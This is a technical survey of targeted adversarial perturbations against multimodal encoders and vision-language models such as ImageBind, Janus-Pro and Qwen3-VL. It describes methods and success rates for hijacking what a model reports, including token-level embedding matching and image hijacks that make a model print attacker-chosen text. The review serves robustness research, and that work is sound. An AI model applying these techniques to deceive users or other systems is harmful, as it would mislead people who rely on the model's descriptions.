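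Another variant needs no surrogate. The attacker sends pictures to the encoder, reads the vectors that come back, and keeps random changes that improve the match. This succeeded 98% of the time on ImageBind, with an average of 18,942 queries per picture, and 100% of the time on AudioCLIP, with an average of 4,112. On Titan, Amazon's commercial embedding service, whose design is unpublished, it succeeded on 30% of 50 pictures. Only 3% of the illusions made on open models worked on Titan directly, but starting the search from them raised the success rate to 42%. The attack cost a little over a dollar per picture at Amazon's prices. Since it needs the vectors, it would not work in this form on a chat service that returns only text.

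### What a match with a caption is worth

Fooling a classifier is easy for an attacker because the target only has to score higher than the other labels the classifier is given. The query-based attack on ImageBind stopped as soon as it had fooled the classifier, when the average similarity between image and target was 0.26, slightly below that of ordinary pictures with their true labels. Zhang, Jha and colleagues then fed the resulting embeddings to BindDiffusion, which generates a picture from an ImageBind embedding, and used a separate classifier to label the pictures. The target was never the classifier's first choice and was among its top five for 3% of the pictures. When they let the search use all 100,000 queries, similarity rose to 0.37, and the target was the first choice for 38% of the pictures and among the top five for 58%.

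With full access to ImageBind and a budget of 16/255, the rates were 64% and 92%. The classifier did worse on images generated from unaltered photographs, recognising only 42% of them correctly. It still gave the altered photographs themselves their true label 77% of the time, compared with 85% before the attack. The attack changed what ImageBind's vectors represented but left most of the photographs recognisable to another network.

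Only one experiment had a language model describe the altered image. The source images were thermal street scenes, and the target text was "A criminal with a gun". PandaGPT, which writes text from ImageBind embeddings, was asked what was in the image. GPT-4o judged that PandaGPT's answer described something unsafe in 68% of cases according to the paper's table (64% according to its text), and in none with unaltered images.

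This is the closest the study comes to a targeted hallucination, but the criterion is loose, because an answer about a fire or a traffic accident would also count as unsafe. The study did not ask PandaGPT in a fresh conversation whether there was a gun, or whether the street was empty. PandaGPT is also unusual in taking the shared embedding itself as input, so the result is weak evidence about LLaVA or Qwen3-VL, which use visual tokens instead.

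### Unaligning Everything

In *Unaligning Everything*, Salman and colleagues applied the embedding-matching procedure from their Jacobian analysis to text targets, again with no limit on how much each pixel could change. The targets were 992 toxic comments of one to three tokens (words or parts of words), and the main model was ImageBind. Every match succeeded according to ImageBind's own classification.

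The changes were small on average but uneven. Over 800 random examples from each combination of picture and text collections, PSNR averaged between 43 and 47 dB, close to the 48 dB that results from changing every value by one level. The largest change within a picture averaged 0.09 for one-token comments, 0.07 for two tokens and 0.03 for three. If those figures use a scale from 0 to 1, the first two are about 23 and 18 levels, more than the 16 levels that a budget of 16/255 allows. The 100% success rate is therefore not directly comparable with the rates that Zhang, Jha and colleagues obtained under fixed budgets.

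One demonstration used web photographs of a stop sign, a road junction, a bridge, a building and a tunnel. After the photographs were matched to the text, ImageBind recognised all five as the sign "speed limit 70". This would be a serious error in a car, but ImageBind was again only choosing the closest text. Salman and colleagues also list BLIP-2, which can write about pictures, among the models they tried, but report no answers from it.

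The matched pictures may also be more sensitive to noise than ordinary photographs. In a companion study, *Intriguing Differences Between Zero-Shot and Systematic Evaluations of Vision-Language Transformer Models*, Salman, Shams and colleagues (2024) took 13,394 photographs from ten ImageNet classes and matched each one to image targets from all nine other classes. ImageBind's accuracy was 99.38% on the originals and zero on the altered versions. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.03 made ImageBind classify most of the altered parachute pictures as parachutes again, while unaltered photographs kept their labels even at 0.3.

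### Text targets and image targets

An image target lies in the region where the encoder already puts photographs, but to reach a text target, the attacker has to push the embedding across the gap between images and text. Liang and colleagues found an average similarity of 0.47 between the CLIP vectors of COCO photographs. In the illusion experiments, ImageNet photographs started with a similarity of only 0.09 to their target labels in ImageBind. For vectors of length 1, squared distance is 2(1 − similarity), which gives 1.06 for an image target and 1.82 for a text target. The comparison is rough because the figures come from different encoders.

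Salman and colleagues also needed more steps to match an image to a text target than to another image. At their smallest step size, a text target took around 40,000 steps and an image target 25,000. At their largest, the counts were 8,000 and 3,000. They did not design these runs as a comparison or report how much the counts vary from picture to picture.

Text targets have an advantage over image targets when the next program compares pictures with text. A picture matched to a photograph of an elephant will probably be only as similar to the word as real elephant photographs are, which is modest, while a picture matched to the caption can score far higher. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report in *Improving Generalizability and Undetectability for Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Pre-trained Models* that image targets do poorly in such tasks. They also found weaknesses in text-target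 illusions. A picture matched to "A photo of an elephant" came first in a search for those exact words but ranked much lower for "A walking elephant". Simple statistical detectors rated the illusions as more anomalous than nearly all ordinary pictures, because their vectors lay so far from those of other photographs.

Reducing one of the two weaknesses limits how far the other can be reduced. Let d be the distance between the centre of the photographs and the centre of the captions that describe the target. If the attacker keeps the vector within a distance r of the photographs' centre to avoid detection, the vector can get no closer than d − r to the captions' centre. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues improved on the original illusions by matching each picture to several captions and several real photographs at once. Their pictures did best in classification, ranking between the 22nd and 71st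 percentile for normality, depending on the detector, compared with about the 1st for the originals. In retrieval they reached only the 3rd to 9th.

Optimising a picture for many captions can also make it match most other captions. In *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval* (2024), a single picture optimised on 100 random text queries became the top result for more than 21,000 of 25,000 other queries. The most successful ordinary picture was the top result for 102. The gap between image and text vectors probably helps, since moving a picture's vector towards the captions in general can bring it closer to them than any ordinary photograph's vector. *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints* (2023) found a similar effect in CLIP and weakened it by moving the centres of the image and text vectors closer together.

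Such a picture is useful for spamming a search engine, but much less useful for making a vision-language model describe a cat. LLaVA's language model was trained on the vectors of real photographs, and its training included no image vectors that sit among captions. The vector of a cat photograph is a more natural target for this purpose, and it is easier to reach.

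## The Janus experiments: matching an average image embedding

In *DeepSeek on a Trip*, Islam, Chacko and colleagues (2025) used pictures as targets and tested the altered images on Janus-Pro, a model that answers questions, which the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a few weeks earlier. When they asked a neutral question about altered COCO photographs, 98.0% of the answers counted as hallucinations of the target picture. Zhang and colleagues reached 38% on Qwen3-VL, but the two experiments used different limits on pixel changes and different definitions of success.

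### How Janus-Pro reads an image

Janus-Pro can both describe and generate pictures, using a separate encoder for each task. The attack involves only the describing side. According to *Janus-Pro* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025), the model scales a picture's longer side to 384 pixels, fills the rest of the square with grey and passes the result to a SigLIP encoder with 16 by 16 pixel patches. This gives a 24 by 24 grid of patch vectors, as in LLaVA. A two-layer connector turns them into 576 visual tokens, each with 2,048 numbers in the 1-billion-parameter version (1B) and 4,096 in the 7-billion-parameter version (7B).

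### The search

The attack minimises an embedding-matching loss like the one in Salman and colleagues' work, but ImageBind already supplies a single vector per picture and Janus-Pro's language model does not use one. Islam and colleagues made one by averaging the patch vectors. With vᵢ(x) for the i-th patch vector of image x, the average and the loss are, apart from a constant factor,

v̄(x) = (1/576) Σᵢ vᵢ(x)

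L(x) = ‖v̄(x) − v̄(t)‖²

The search uses the same kind of loop as the attack of Zini and colleagues, but it matches average embeddings instead of full ones. The learning rate sets the size of each step, and the loop runs until the match meets preset stopping thresholds.

The procedure does not limit how much a pixel value can change. Under a fixed limit, an attack on a difficult pair of images fails. Here the search can continue until the embeddings match, so a difficult pair is more likely to produce a more distorted image. The success rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how distorted the images are.

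Averaging also makes the target much easier to match. In the 7B model, matching every visual token would mean fitting 576 × 4,096 numbers, or about 2.4 million, by adjusting 384 × 384 × 3 = 442,368 colour values. Matching the average means fitting at most 4,096 numbers. The counting argument that fails for the full set of visual tokens therefore applies to their average. At any image, at least 438,272 dimensions of pixel change leave the average unchanged, to a first approximation.

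### Equal averages, unequal tokens

But the language model receives the 576 tokens, not their average, and very different sets of tokens can have the same average. For example, suppose a picture has only two patches, and each patch's token has two numbers, the first measuring how cat-like the patch is and the second how wall-like. (Real embedding numbers seldom have such clear meanings.) The target shows a cat on the left and a wall on the right.

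| Set of tokens | Left patch | Right patch | Average | Squared distance from the target's tokens, per patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | (4, 0) | (0, 2) | (2, 1) | 0 |
| Sides swapped | (0, 2) | (4, 0) | (2, 1) | 20 |
| Blend in both patches | (2, 1) | (2, 1) | (2, 1) | 5 |
| Extreme values | (10, −3) | (−6, 5) | (2, 1) | 45 |

The loss is zero for all four rows, but only the top row contains the vectors the language model would receive from the target picture. The vectors in the bottom row may not resemble those of any photograph.

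The same point holds for any number of patches. Let eᵢ be the difference between the altered picture's i-th token and the target's, and ē the average of these differences. Then

(1/N) Σᵢ ‖eᵢ‖² = ‖ē‖² + (1/N) Σᵢ ‖eᵢ − ē‖²

The left side measures how badly the tokens match, one by one. The attack reduces only the first term on the right. The other term, which measures how much the mismatch varies from patch to patch, can be arbitrarily large, because fixing the average of 576 token vectors still leaves 575 of them free.

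The connector can add a further discrepancy. If the attacker takes the average at the encoder's output, the tokens still pass through the connector, which is nonlinear and treats each one separately. If it replaced negative numbers with zero, for example, the extreme tokens in the table would become (10, 0) and (0, 5), with an average of (5, 2.5), while the target's average would stay at (2, 1).

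The average also gives every patch the same weight. Janus-Pro scales a COCO photograph of 640 by 480 pixels to 384 by 288 and fills the remaining 6 of the 24 rows of patches with grey padding, so a quarter of the vectors in the average come from padding. Those vectors may still carry information about the photograph, because the encoder's layers mix information between patches.

### Why the attack may work all the same

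Islam and colleagues do not explain why matching the average is enough to change the model's answers. The way a language model uses its tokens suggests a partial explanation. A transformer collects information through attention, in which each position takes a weighted average of the vectors at other positions. Leaving aside the rescaling that comes before this step, what one attention head (one of several such units in a layer) takes from the image tokens is

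Σᵢ αᵢ W vᵢ = s W v̄ + W Σᵢ (αᵢ − s/N) vᵢ

where W is a learned matrix, the αᵢ are the attention weights and s is their sum. If a head spreads its attention evenly over the picture, the second term disappears and the head responds only to the average. An altered image with the target's average would then look the same to that head as the target itself. A request for a general description may well draw on heads like this, at least in the early layers.

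Heads with uneven attention behave differently. In the toy example, suppose a head puts 0.9 of its weight on the most cat-like patch. Its output is (3.6, 0.2) for both the target and the swapped version, because it gives the cat patch the same weight on either side. For the blend, its output is only (2, 1), which represents a fainter cat mixed with wall. A model could therefore plausibly report the cat in all three cases, and would make mistakes mainly on questions about where the cat is or what else is in the image.

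The loss also favours blends because its gradient with respect to each token, (2/N)(v̄(x) − v̄(t)), is the same for every patch. If tokens could move freely, they would all shift by the same vector. Suppose the source has two wall patches of different strengths, with tokens (0, 5) and (0, 1) and an average of (0, 3). The shift needed to match the target average is (2, −2), which gives (2, 3) and (2, −1). Both patches are now equally cat-like, and the contrast between them from the source picture is unchanged.

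This uniform shift is also the smallest change that reaches the target's average. Its total squared length is 16, compared with 42 for moving each token to the target's token in the same place. An attacker who changes pixels can't move each token freely, and some patches will respond more than others. But the calculation predicts that an attack on the average will tend to add the target's content to the scene without fully removing the source's. The published answers fit this prediction, since they often mix the two pictures.

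One could directly test whether the average alone carries enough information to identify the main object by replacing all 576 tokens of an ordinary photograph with copies of their average and asking Janus-Pro to describe it. If the model could not name the object, the attack would have to work through something else that the search changes while matching the average, such as individual tokens that move close to the target's.

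### Questions and scoring

Islam and colleagues built their benchmark, LSD-Hallucination, from three image collections: COCO photographs, pictures generated by OpenAI's DALL·E 3, and SVIT, a large set of images with questions and answers for training vision-language models. The generated pictures are a helpful check, because an attack that worked only on COCO might depend on the kind of photographs common in the encoder's training data.

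The experiments used neutral questions, which give no hint of what the attacker wants the model to report, and target questions, which ask about the content of the target picture and so suggest the false answer. Both kinds had an open form that allows any answer and a closed form that restricts the answer to fixed options. Meta's language model LLaMA-3.1 then judged whether each answer contained a hallucination.

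The main results on COCO come from the runs with a learning rate of 0.001:

| Question | Hallucination rate, clean images | Hallucination rate, altered images |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral, open form | 1.0% | 98.0% |
| About the target | 10.0% | 97.5% |

The neutral question gives stronger evidence. A model that tends to agree with the person asking may say there is a cat because the question mentions one, which could be why the clean rate is ten times higher for target questions. An open request to describe the picture doesn't mention the target, so if the target appears in the answer, the image almost certainly caused it.

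Sampling error is not much of a concern. The COCO rates correspond to 196, 195, 2 and 20 cases out of 200, and the 95% confidence interval for 196 successes in 200 independent trials runs from about 95% to 99%. Some of the other rates are puzzling. One on SVIT is 88.3%, which would be 176.6 cases out of 200, so either the number of scored answers varied or the table contains an error. Neither would change the overall picture.

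### What the 98% counts

The judge counts any trace of the target as a hallucination. If the source photograph shows a dog on stone steps and the target shows a cat on a sofa, "A cat is sleeping on a sofa" counts, but so does "A dog and a cat are sitting on stone steps", and so might "A dog is lying on steps next to a cushion". Only the first description replaces the scene. The other two correctly mention the dog, so they would not count under the rule that Zhang and colleagues used, which also requires the model to deny the original object.

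Another of the study's measures suggests that many answers were of this mixed kind. ROUGE-L scores the overlap between two texts by the longest sequence of words that appears in both in the same order, with gaps allowed. On COCO, the answers scored 0.42 against the source's description and 0.45 against the target's. If the altered images had replaced the scene completely, the target score would probably be clearly higher than the source score.

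ROUGE-L is a crude measure here, though. "A dog lies on stone steps" and "A cat lies on stone steps" share five words out of six and score 0.83, although they name different animals. Stock phrases in image descriptions also raise the score for any pair of texts. The near-equal scores are therefore consistent with a blend of source and target, but they can't show what share of the answers were blends. It would have been more informative to ask the model in a fresh conversation whether the dog is there and report how often it answers no.

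Islam and colleagues gave the judge more lenient instructions for clean images than for altered ones, so the two columns of the table don't measure quite the same thing. Some of the gap between 1.0% and 98.0% may come from the wording of the instructions. They also did not check the judge's decisions against those of people.

The clean rate of 10.0% on target questions is similar to Janus-Pro's error rate on POPE, a benchmark of yes/no questions about whether an object is present in a COCO photograph. Chen and colleagues reported scores of 87.4 for the 7B model and 86.2 for the 1B model, so both were wrong on roughly one question in eight. Those errors were on unaltered photographs and include missed objects as well as invented ones. Even if a stricter judge had doubled or tripled the clean rate, the attack would still have had a very large effect.

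The 1.0% on the neutral question is weaker evidence of how reliable the model is in general. *Understanding Unified VLMs* (2026) tests Janus on the hallucination questions of another benchmark, MME, about the existence, number, position and colour of objects. The model scored 378.33 out of 800. MME asks two questions per image and gives extra credit when both answers are right, so random guessing would score about 300. A decoding method that compares the model's word probabilities for an image with those for a noisy copy raised the score to 466.67, and adjusting 15 attention heads as well raised it to 475.00. Nobody had altered these images to deceive the model, so a wrong answer about a count or a position on an attacked image could easily be an ordinary error.

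### How much the pictures changed

With no limit on each pixel, the only guide to the size of the change is a similarity score for the whole image. Islam and colleagues give PSNR in decibels, which is hard to picture but easy to convert. On the usual scale of 0 to 255,

PSNR = 20 log₁₀(255 / RMSE), so RMSE = 255 / 10^(PSNR/20)

where RMSE is the root mean squared error, a kind of average change per colour value that gives extra weight to large changes. Their figures include 31.9 dB and 21.7 dB. For 31.9 dB, the divisor is 10^1.595, or about 39.4, and the error is about 6.5 brightness levels. For 21.7 dB, the divisor is about 12.2 and the error is about 21 levels.

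These numbers can be compared with the limits in attacks that do have a budget. The largest change in a picture is at least its root mean squared error, so a picture at 31.9 dB must contain values that moved by at least 7 levels, which is more than an attack limited to 4/255 allows. A picture at 21.7 dB could not have come from an attack limited to 16/255, the largest budget in most of the experiments described so far. If the figures are averages over many pictures, the average error is, if anything, a little higher than the conversion gives, because a few badly distorted pictures add more error than a few clean ones remove.

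Changes distributed in different ways can have the same root mean squared error. An error of 6.5 levels could mean that every value moved by about 6 or 7, which would look like faint grain and might go unnoticed in a photograph of foliage. It could also mean that a tenth of the values moved by about 20 levels and the rest did not change. If the changed values were all in a patch of clear sky, a viewer would probably see them. An average error of 21 levels would be hard to hide in any image.

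So the 98.0% success rate is not evidence that Janus-Pro is more vulnerable than Qwen3-VL. The attack on Janus-Pro was judged by a looser criterion and could change the pixels more, and its success rate would probably fall if either were tightened. We can't tell by how much from the published numbers. Measuring the drop would require rerunning the attack at several fixed limits on pixel changes, with the same judge instructions for clean and altered images.

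### From the larger model to the smaller one

Islam and colleagues also tested images made on the 7B model against the 1B model, and the attack transferred only weakly. This is a little surprising, because both models start from the same pretrained SigLIP encoder, and an attack on an encoder should transfer to any model that shares it. Adversarial illusions made on ImageBind, for example, always fooled a closely related OpenCLIP model.

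One possible reason is that the two encoders are no longer the same. *Janus* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), the paper on the earlier version of the model, describes three stages of training. The image encoder stays fixed during the first two, while the connector and then the language model learn to use its output. The last stage updates everything except the encoder for generating images. Chen and colleagues list several changes to this recipe for Janus-Pro, none of which concerns the encoder. They trained the two sizes separately. At 128 examples per step, the last stage took 80,000 steps (about 10.2 million examples) for the 1B model and 40,000 steps (about 5.1 million examples) for the 7B model. This would have made the two copies of SigLIP differ to some degree, though neither paper measures how much.

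The drift may not fully explain why the attack failed to transfer. Nothing in the search favored changes that work on more than one encoder, and with many steps and no limit on the pixels, it may have found changes that exploit details of a single one. It's also possible that the altered images did move the 1B model's average vector towards the target, but its smaller language model responded less strongly. It would be easy to tell these explanations apart by passing the images through the 1B encoder and measuring how far their average vectors are from the target's. If the distance is still small, the encoder did not stop the transfer.

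Comparing the two sizes of Janus can't show whether larger models resist such attacks better, and Islam and colleagues make conflicting statements about this. Besides size, the models differ in the length of their tokens, the number of layers in the language model (24 and 30) and the amount of fine-tuning. More importantly, the search matches image embeddings without using the language model, so a larger language model doesn't make the matching harder. Size could still affect what the model does with tokens that are half dog and half cat. A more capable model might notice the contradiction, or it might make up a more coherent story to explain it.

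### Replication and later work

The study is a preprint from February 2025, and there seems to be no independent replication of it. Zhang and colleagues, who discuss many earlier targeted attacks, do not cite it. A replication would take little effort or compute, because DeepSeek has published the models and code, the images are only 384 pixels wide, and the search needs gradients only from the encoder. The most useful addition would be a run that matches the same pairs of pictures token by token, with the same limit on pixel changes. It would show how much of the false scene depends on the positional information that averaging discards.

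*GHOST*, a related method presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, automatically stress-tests vision-language models. It also searches for an image embedding that makes a model report an absent object, but it then generates new images instead of slightly changing the pixels of an existing one. Because the aim is to find a model's weak points, the generated image must leave the object out while the model still reports it. This condition is stricter than matching the average embedding of an image that contains the object, because an embedding close to a real cat's may produce an image with a cat in it.

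## Experiments that match every visual token

Matching the average of the patch vectors made Janus-Pro report the target picture, but often mixed with the original scene. Zhang and colleagues, who turned the dog on the stone steps into a cat, instead matched the visual tokens one by one, a method they call token-level representation alignment (TokRA). They ran it under fixed perturbation budgets and counted full success only when the model also denied that the original object was there.

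### How TokRA works

TokRA relies on the fixed link between a token's position and a block of the image. It resizes the target image to the source's dimensions without cropping, so that the i-th token covers the same block in both images. With fₛ⁽ⁱ⁾(x) for the i-th token of image x in stream s, N tokens per stream, and the four streams that Qwen3-VL's language model receives, the loss is

L(x) = −(1/4) Σₛ (1/N) Σᵢ cos( fₛ⁽ⁱ⁾(x), fₛ⁽ⁱ⁾(t) )

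The loss reaches its minimum of −1 when every token points in the same direction as the target's token in the same place. In the two-patch example from the Janus experiments, a loss on the average token has the same value for all four sets of tokens. However, the cosine similarity to the target, averaged over the tokens, is 0 for the swapped version, 0.67 for the blend, 0.80 for the extreme values and 1 for the target itself. Cosine similarity ignores the length of the vectors, so the extreme tokens have a higher similarity than the blend although they lie further from the target's.

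TokRA defines the pixel change as δ = ε·tanh(δ_raw) and adjusts δ_raw for 500 steps. Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, no colour value can change by more than the budget, ε. The search starts from the unaltered image and needs gradients through the encoder and connector, but not the language model. Zhang and colleagues then rounded the result to whole colour levels and saved it losslessly.

Since the tokens can't all be matched exactly, the experiment tests whether a partial match is enough to change the model's answers.

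### The strict test

Zhang and colleagues asked Qwen3-VL for a one-word label of the main subject in each COCO photograph and kept 102 common categories. They drew 469 pairs of source and target images, ranging from pairs with unrelated labels to pairs with closely related ones. For each altered image, they put four questions to the model, each in a fresh conversation:

- what the main object is
- what one sentence describes the image
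- whether the target object is there
- whether the source object is there

Complete replacement requires the model to name the target, confirm it and deny the source, all in readable answers. The fourth answer, a one-sentence description, must also be readable, but its content doesn't count because the model can choose what to mention.

| Budget | Qwen3-VL: confirms the target | Qwen3-VL: complete replacement | Qwen2.5-VL: confirms the target | Qwen2.5-VL: complete replacement |
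|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 35.0% | 8.7% | 38.8% | 6.8% |
| 4/255 | 80.6% | 38.2% | 79.5% | 33.0% |
| 8/255 | 98.3% | 64.4% | 96.4% | 66.1% |

At 16/255, complete replacement on Qwen3-VL rose to 72%. The figures for Qwen2.5-VL were similar, even though that model has a different encoder and no DeepStack streams.

The confirmation rates need a baseline because a source photograph may already contain the target object, and models sometimes answer yes about objects that aren't there. The study's weakest attack provides a rough baseline. It changed colour values by at most one level and left nearly all answers about the main object unaffected, yet the model confirmed the target in 8.1% of the images and denied the source in only 0.4%. A small part of each confirmation rate may therefore be unrelated to the attack, but the model almost never denies the source by accident.

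One LLM, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, judged all the answers, and nobody checked its decisions against human judgments. This matters less than in the Janus study. Two of the three questions that decide the score have yes/no answers, which leave little to judge. The third asks for an object's name, and the judge accepted synonyms but not broader or narrower terms.

The choice of pairs may matter more. In 98 of the 469 pairs, the two labels fall in the closest of five similarity groups, where dog and cat probably belong too. The study doesn't report success by group, so it is unclear whether turning a dog into a lamp is harder than turning it into a cat.

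### Four outcomes instead of two

Zhang and colleagues also sorted every result into one of four states. In degeneration, at least one answer is unreadable. In source retention, the answers are readable but the model does not confirm the target. In partial replacement, the model confirms the target but either fails to name it as the main object or still reports the source. In complete replacement, the model confirms the target, names it as the main object, and does not report the source.

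For TokRA at 4/255, 38.2% of the pairs ended in complete replacement, where the false object displaced the real one, and 42.4% ended in partial replacement. A yes/no score would count partial replacements as failures, although in each case the model's output stated that the attacker's chosen object was present. If that is enough for a targeted hallucination, the rate at this budget is about 80%, minus the baseline.

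When the budget rises above 4/255, TokRA's share of partial replacements shrinks as pairs move to complete replacement. The name "source retention" is misleading because the state also includes cases where the model confirms neither object.

### Optimising the answer instead of the tokens

An attacker with the whole model's weights can optimise the pixels without matching visual tokens, until a chosen text becomes the most likely answer. Schlarmann and Hein (2023), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multi-Modal Foundation Models*, attacked OpenFlamingo, an open vision-language model, this way. Given only the altered image and a prompt, the model produced the caption "Please reset your password" for 52% of COCO photographs at a perturbation limit of 1/255 and for all of them at 4/255. The attack produced a longer false sentence about vaccination 4% of the time at 1/255 and 84% at 4/255.

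In *Image Hijacks* (2023), Bailey, Ong and colleagues optimised each image over tens of thousands of different user instructions, so that it would work whatever the user asked. With pixel changes limited to 4/255, LLaVA printed a fixed string 94% of the time. Another image was meant to make the model answer as though the Eiffel Tower had moved to Rome, and they tested it with 20 questions, such as which landmarks are nearby. None of the answers were consistent with the move at 4/255, 10% were at 16/255, and 85% were when the pixels could change without limit. The false fact concerns the world rather than the picture, so this isn't a visual hallucination, but it illustrates how much larger the pixel changes need to be to make a model assert a false fact consistently than to make it print a fixed string.

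Zhang and colleagues compared TokRA with an attack of this kind. They optimised each image to make Qwen3-VL answer the question about the main object with the target's label, then asked the other questions. The rate of complete replacement stayed around 24% from 4/255 to 16/255. At 4/255, this attack did better than TokRA on the question it was optimised for and about as well on confirming the target, but worse at making the model describe the target in a sentence or deny the source. Its loss contains no term for the source object, so the attack is not optimised to remove that object.

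The plateau partly results from how Zhang and colleagues set up the search. It changes each pixel value by half a level per step and stops as soon as the target label is the most likely answer. If it stops within eight steps, no value has moved by more than four levels, so the image is identical whether the budget is 4/255 or 16/255. They stopped early because longer searches made the model's language worse. They also optimised for a single question, while Bailey and colleagues used thousands of prompts. The 24% therefore applies only to one simple version of the attack, and a version that also optimised for denying the source might do considerably better.

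### Removing the source without installing the target

The other comparison adapts the untargeted method in *PA-Attack* (Mei, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The original method pushes an image's tokens away from their clean values and towards a "prototype", an average of features from a group of photographs unlike the image. It concentrates on the tokens that receive the most attention in the encoder. At 4/255, it cut LLaVA-1.5's scores on five benchmarks by an average of 79%.

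To make the attack targeted, Zhang and colleagues replaced the prototype with the target image's features. On images, the attack achieved no complete replacements at any perturbation budget. As the budget grew from 4/255 to 16/255, the share of images for which Qwen3-VL denied the source rose from 7.5% to 30.9%, but the model named the target in less than 1% of cases at every budget. On video at 16/255, it denied the source 74% of the time and named the target 4% of the time.

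This fits the argument that a targeted hallucination has two parts, and it complements the comparison with output-text attacks, which add the target but often leave the source. It is much weaker evidence about PA-Attack itself. The adapted version matches only the features that feed the main stream of visual tokens and ignores the three DeepStack streams. It also changes each value by four levels per step, so under a budget of 2/255 or less, a step can move a value from one limit to the other and the search cannot converge. The step size can't be the only problem, since the attack also failed at 16/255.

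### Semantic fusion

The tabby cat on the source image's stone steps is an example of what Zhang and colleagues call semantic fusion, in which one coherent description combines content from both images. The example still counts as a complete replacement because "complete" refers only to the main object, and none of the scored questions are about the background.

Two video examples, both at 1/255, show the same pattern. Given a film clip altered to match a video of someone peeling potatoes, the model described a woman outdoors peeling a cylindrical object with a knife. The peeling came from the target, while the woman, the outdoor setting and a watermark came from the film. Asked for the main object or activity, the model answered "banana", which was in neither video. Given a cat video altered to match one about sauce, the model described someone pouring and scraping a creamy liquid, with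 the red-capped bottle and patterned tiles from the cat video in the background.

A partial match would probably produce something like this. With a small budget, each token moves only part of the way to the target's token, so the tokens may contain information about both scenes. A language model trained to describe real photographs, which each show one scene, will tend to write about only one.

Zhang and colleagues describe the language model as rationalising contradictory signals into a single story, but their evidence doesn't establish this. The encoder mixes information between patches, so it could already have merged the two scenes into something like a cat on steps, which the language model then reported accurately. Deciding between these explanations would require examining the tokens. How often fusion occurs is also unclear, because the evidence consists of a few examples. The partial-replacement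 rate doesn't measure it, since fusion also occurs in complete replacements.

### Why video seems easier

Zhang and colleagues tested 128 pairs of five-second clips. At a budget of 1/255, TokRA completely replaced the main content in 35.9% of them, and the model confirmed the target in 70.3%. Complete replacement rose to 63.3% at 2/255. On still images, the 1/255 budget produced almost no complete replacements.

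With 128 pairs, the 95% confidence interval for the 35.9% runs from about 28% to 45%, so sampling error can't explain the difference from images. The videos come from another dataset, though, and may be easier for other reasons, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge.

The way Qwen3-VL processes video could also contribute. It groups sampled frames into pairs and treats a still image as a single pair. A video token covers the same block in two frames, so the attacker can adjust twice as many colour values per token. How much this helps depends on how differently the encoder treats the two frames.

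The number of tokens doesn't seem to be the reason. At 2/255, Zhang and colleagues varied the sampling rate from 0.5 to 4 frames per second, which raised the number of visual tokens from 896 to 4,480. TokRA's complete replacement rate stayed between 55% and 63%, while the output-text attack's rate fell from 17% to 6%, mainly because the model denied the source less often. Each extra frame may make the model more likely to report the original content.

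This test also indicates how noisy the results are. The model sampled the same four frames of each clip at 0.5 and 1 frame per second, yet the output-text attack made it deny the source for 51.6% of clips in one run and 40.6% in the other. Differences of a few points between settings therefore mean little.

TokRA changes only the frames that the model will sample. A system that samples at a different rate would pick up unaltered frames, so the attacker has to know the rate in advance.

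### Three streams did better than four

TokRA's rationale is that an attack should control everything the language model sees. Zhang and colleagues tested this on the 469 image pairs at 4/255 by changing which tokens the loss matches:

| Tokens matched | Names the target | Confirms the target | Complete replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main stream only | 22.2% | 45.6% | 12.6% |
| Three DeepStack streams only | 64.4% | 89.8% | 50.1% |
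| All four streams, before the connector | 62.5% | 89.6% | 47.1% |
| All four streams, after the connector (TokRA) | 54.2% | 80.6% | 38.2% |

In the same study, leaving out the main stream increased complete replacements from 179 pairs to 235. An attacker with the model's weights could therefore do better than the reported 38.2% at this budget.

The result seems to conflict with the recolouring experiment of Du and colleagues, in which only edits to Qwen3-VL's main stream changed the answers. But they could edit each stream separately, whereas a change to the pixels affects all four. The DeepStack features come from layers 8, 16 and 24 of the encoder, and the main stream comes from layer 27. An image whose features match the target's at layer 24 has probably moved towards the target at layer 27 as well.

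On this reading, the DeepStack loss works better because it guides the search at several depths. The main stream is the output of the whole encoder and may be harder to steer in 500 steps, so giving it a quarter of the total weight could pull the search away from changes that work. One could test this by measuring how closely the main stream matches the target's after an attack on the DeepStack streams alone.

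The ablation also explains much of PA-Attack's poor result. PA-Attack targets only the features behind the main stream, and TokRA achieves 12.6% when limited to those features, so PA-Attack would be unlikely to do better. The third row shows that matching features before the connector isn't a handicap in itself.

None of these runs isolates the value of matching tokens by position, because none of them matches only the average token of each stream.

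### Failure on LLaVA and untested conditions

On LLaVA-1.5, TokRA did not converge within 500 steps, and Zhang and colleagues left the model out of their results. This doesn't show that LLaVA is robust, because in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026), targeted attacks aimed at a particular caption succeeded nearly 100% of the time on LLaVA with its original CLIP encoder. LLaVA-1.5's tokens are probably harder to match. Each one starts from a patch of 14 by 14 pixels, or 588 colour values, compared with 3,072 for a Qwen3-VL token, so the attacker has fewer values to adjust per token. TokRA might also have converged with more steps or a different step size.

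All the successful attacks used conditions that favour the attacker. Zhang and colleagues computed each change on the model they then tested, at the resolution the model would use, and stored the result losslessly. They did not try the images on other models or after compression or rescaling. They say this was deliberate, so that they could measure what it takes to replace content separately from what it takes to survive such processing. Changes of one level seem especially unlikely to survive, since ordinary JPEG compression often alters pixel values by more than that.

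The results therefore support the claim that models only looked safe at 4/255 and below, but they support it only for an attacker who has the weights and controls the exact file. They don't show that someone could mislead a deployed service with a change this small. Attacks meant to transfer to closed models usually need 8/255 or 16/255, and part of that larger change is needed to make the attack transfer.

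### Lower success with a simpler search

Zini and colleagues also used the encoder's weights to match a target image, but with budgets three to twelve times as large as 4/255. They took 1,000 random pairs of ImageNet photographs and asked each model for a one-sentence description of the altered image. They then used a small language model, Granite-4.0-micro, to check whether that description was close in meaning to the target's description.

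| Model | Targeted, 0.05 | Targeted, 0.10 | Targeted, 0.20 | Untargeted, 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-Vision-3.2-2B | 41.2% | 47.1% | 45.9% | 99.8% |
| FastVLM-7B | 26.4% | 27.7% | 29.5% | 99.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 9.2% | 20.9% | 25.0% | 93.7% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 2.0% | 1.6% | 1.6% | 93.0% |

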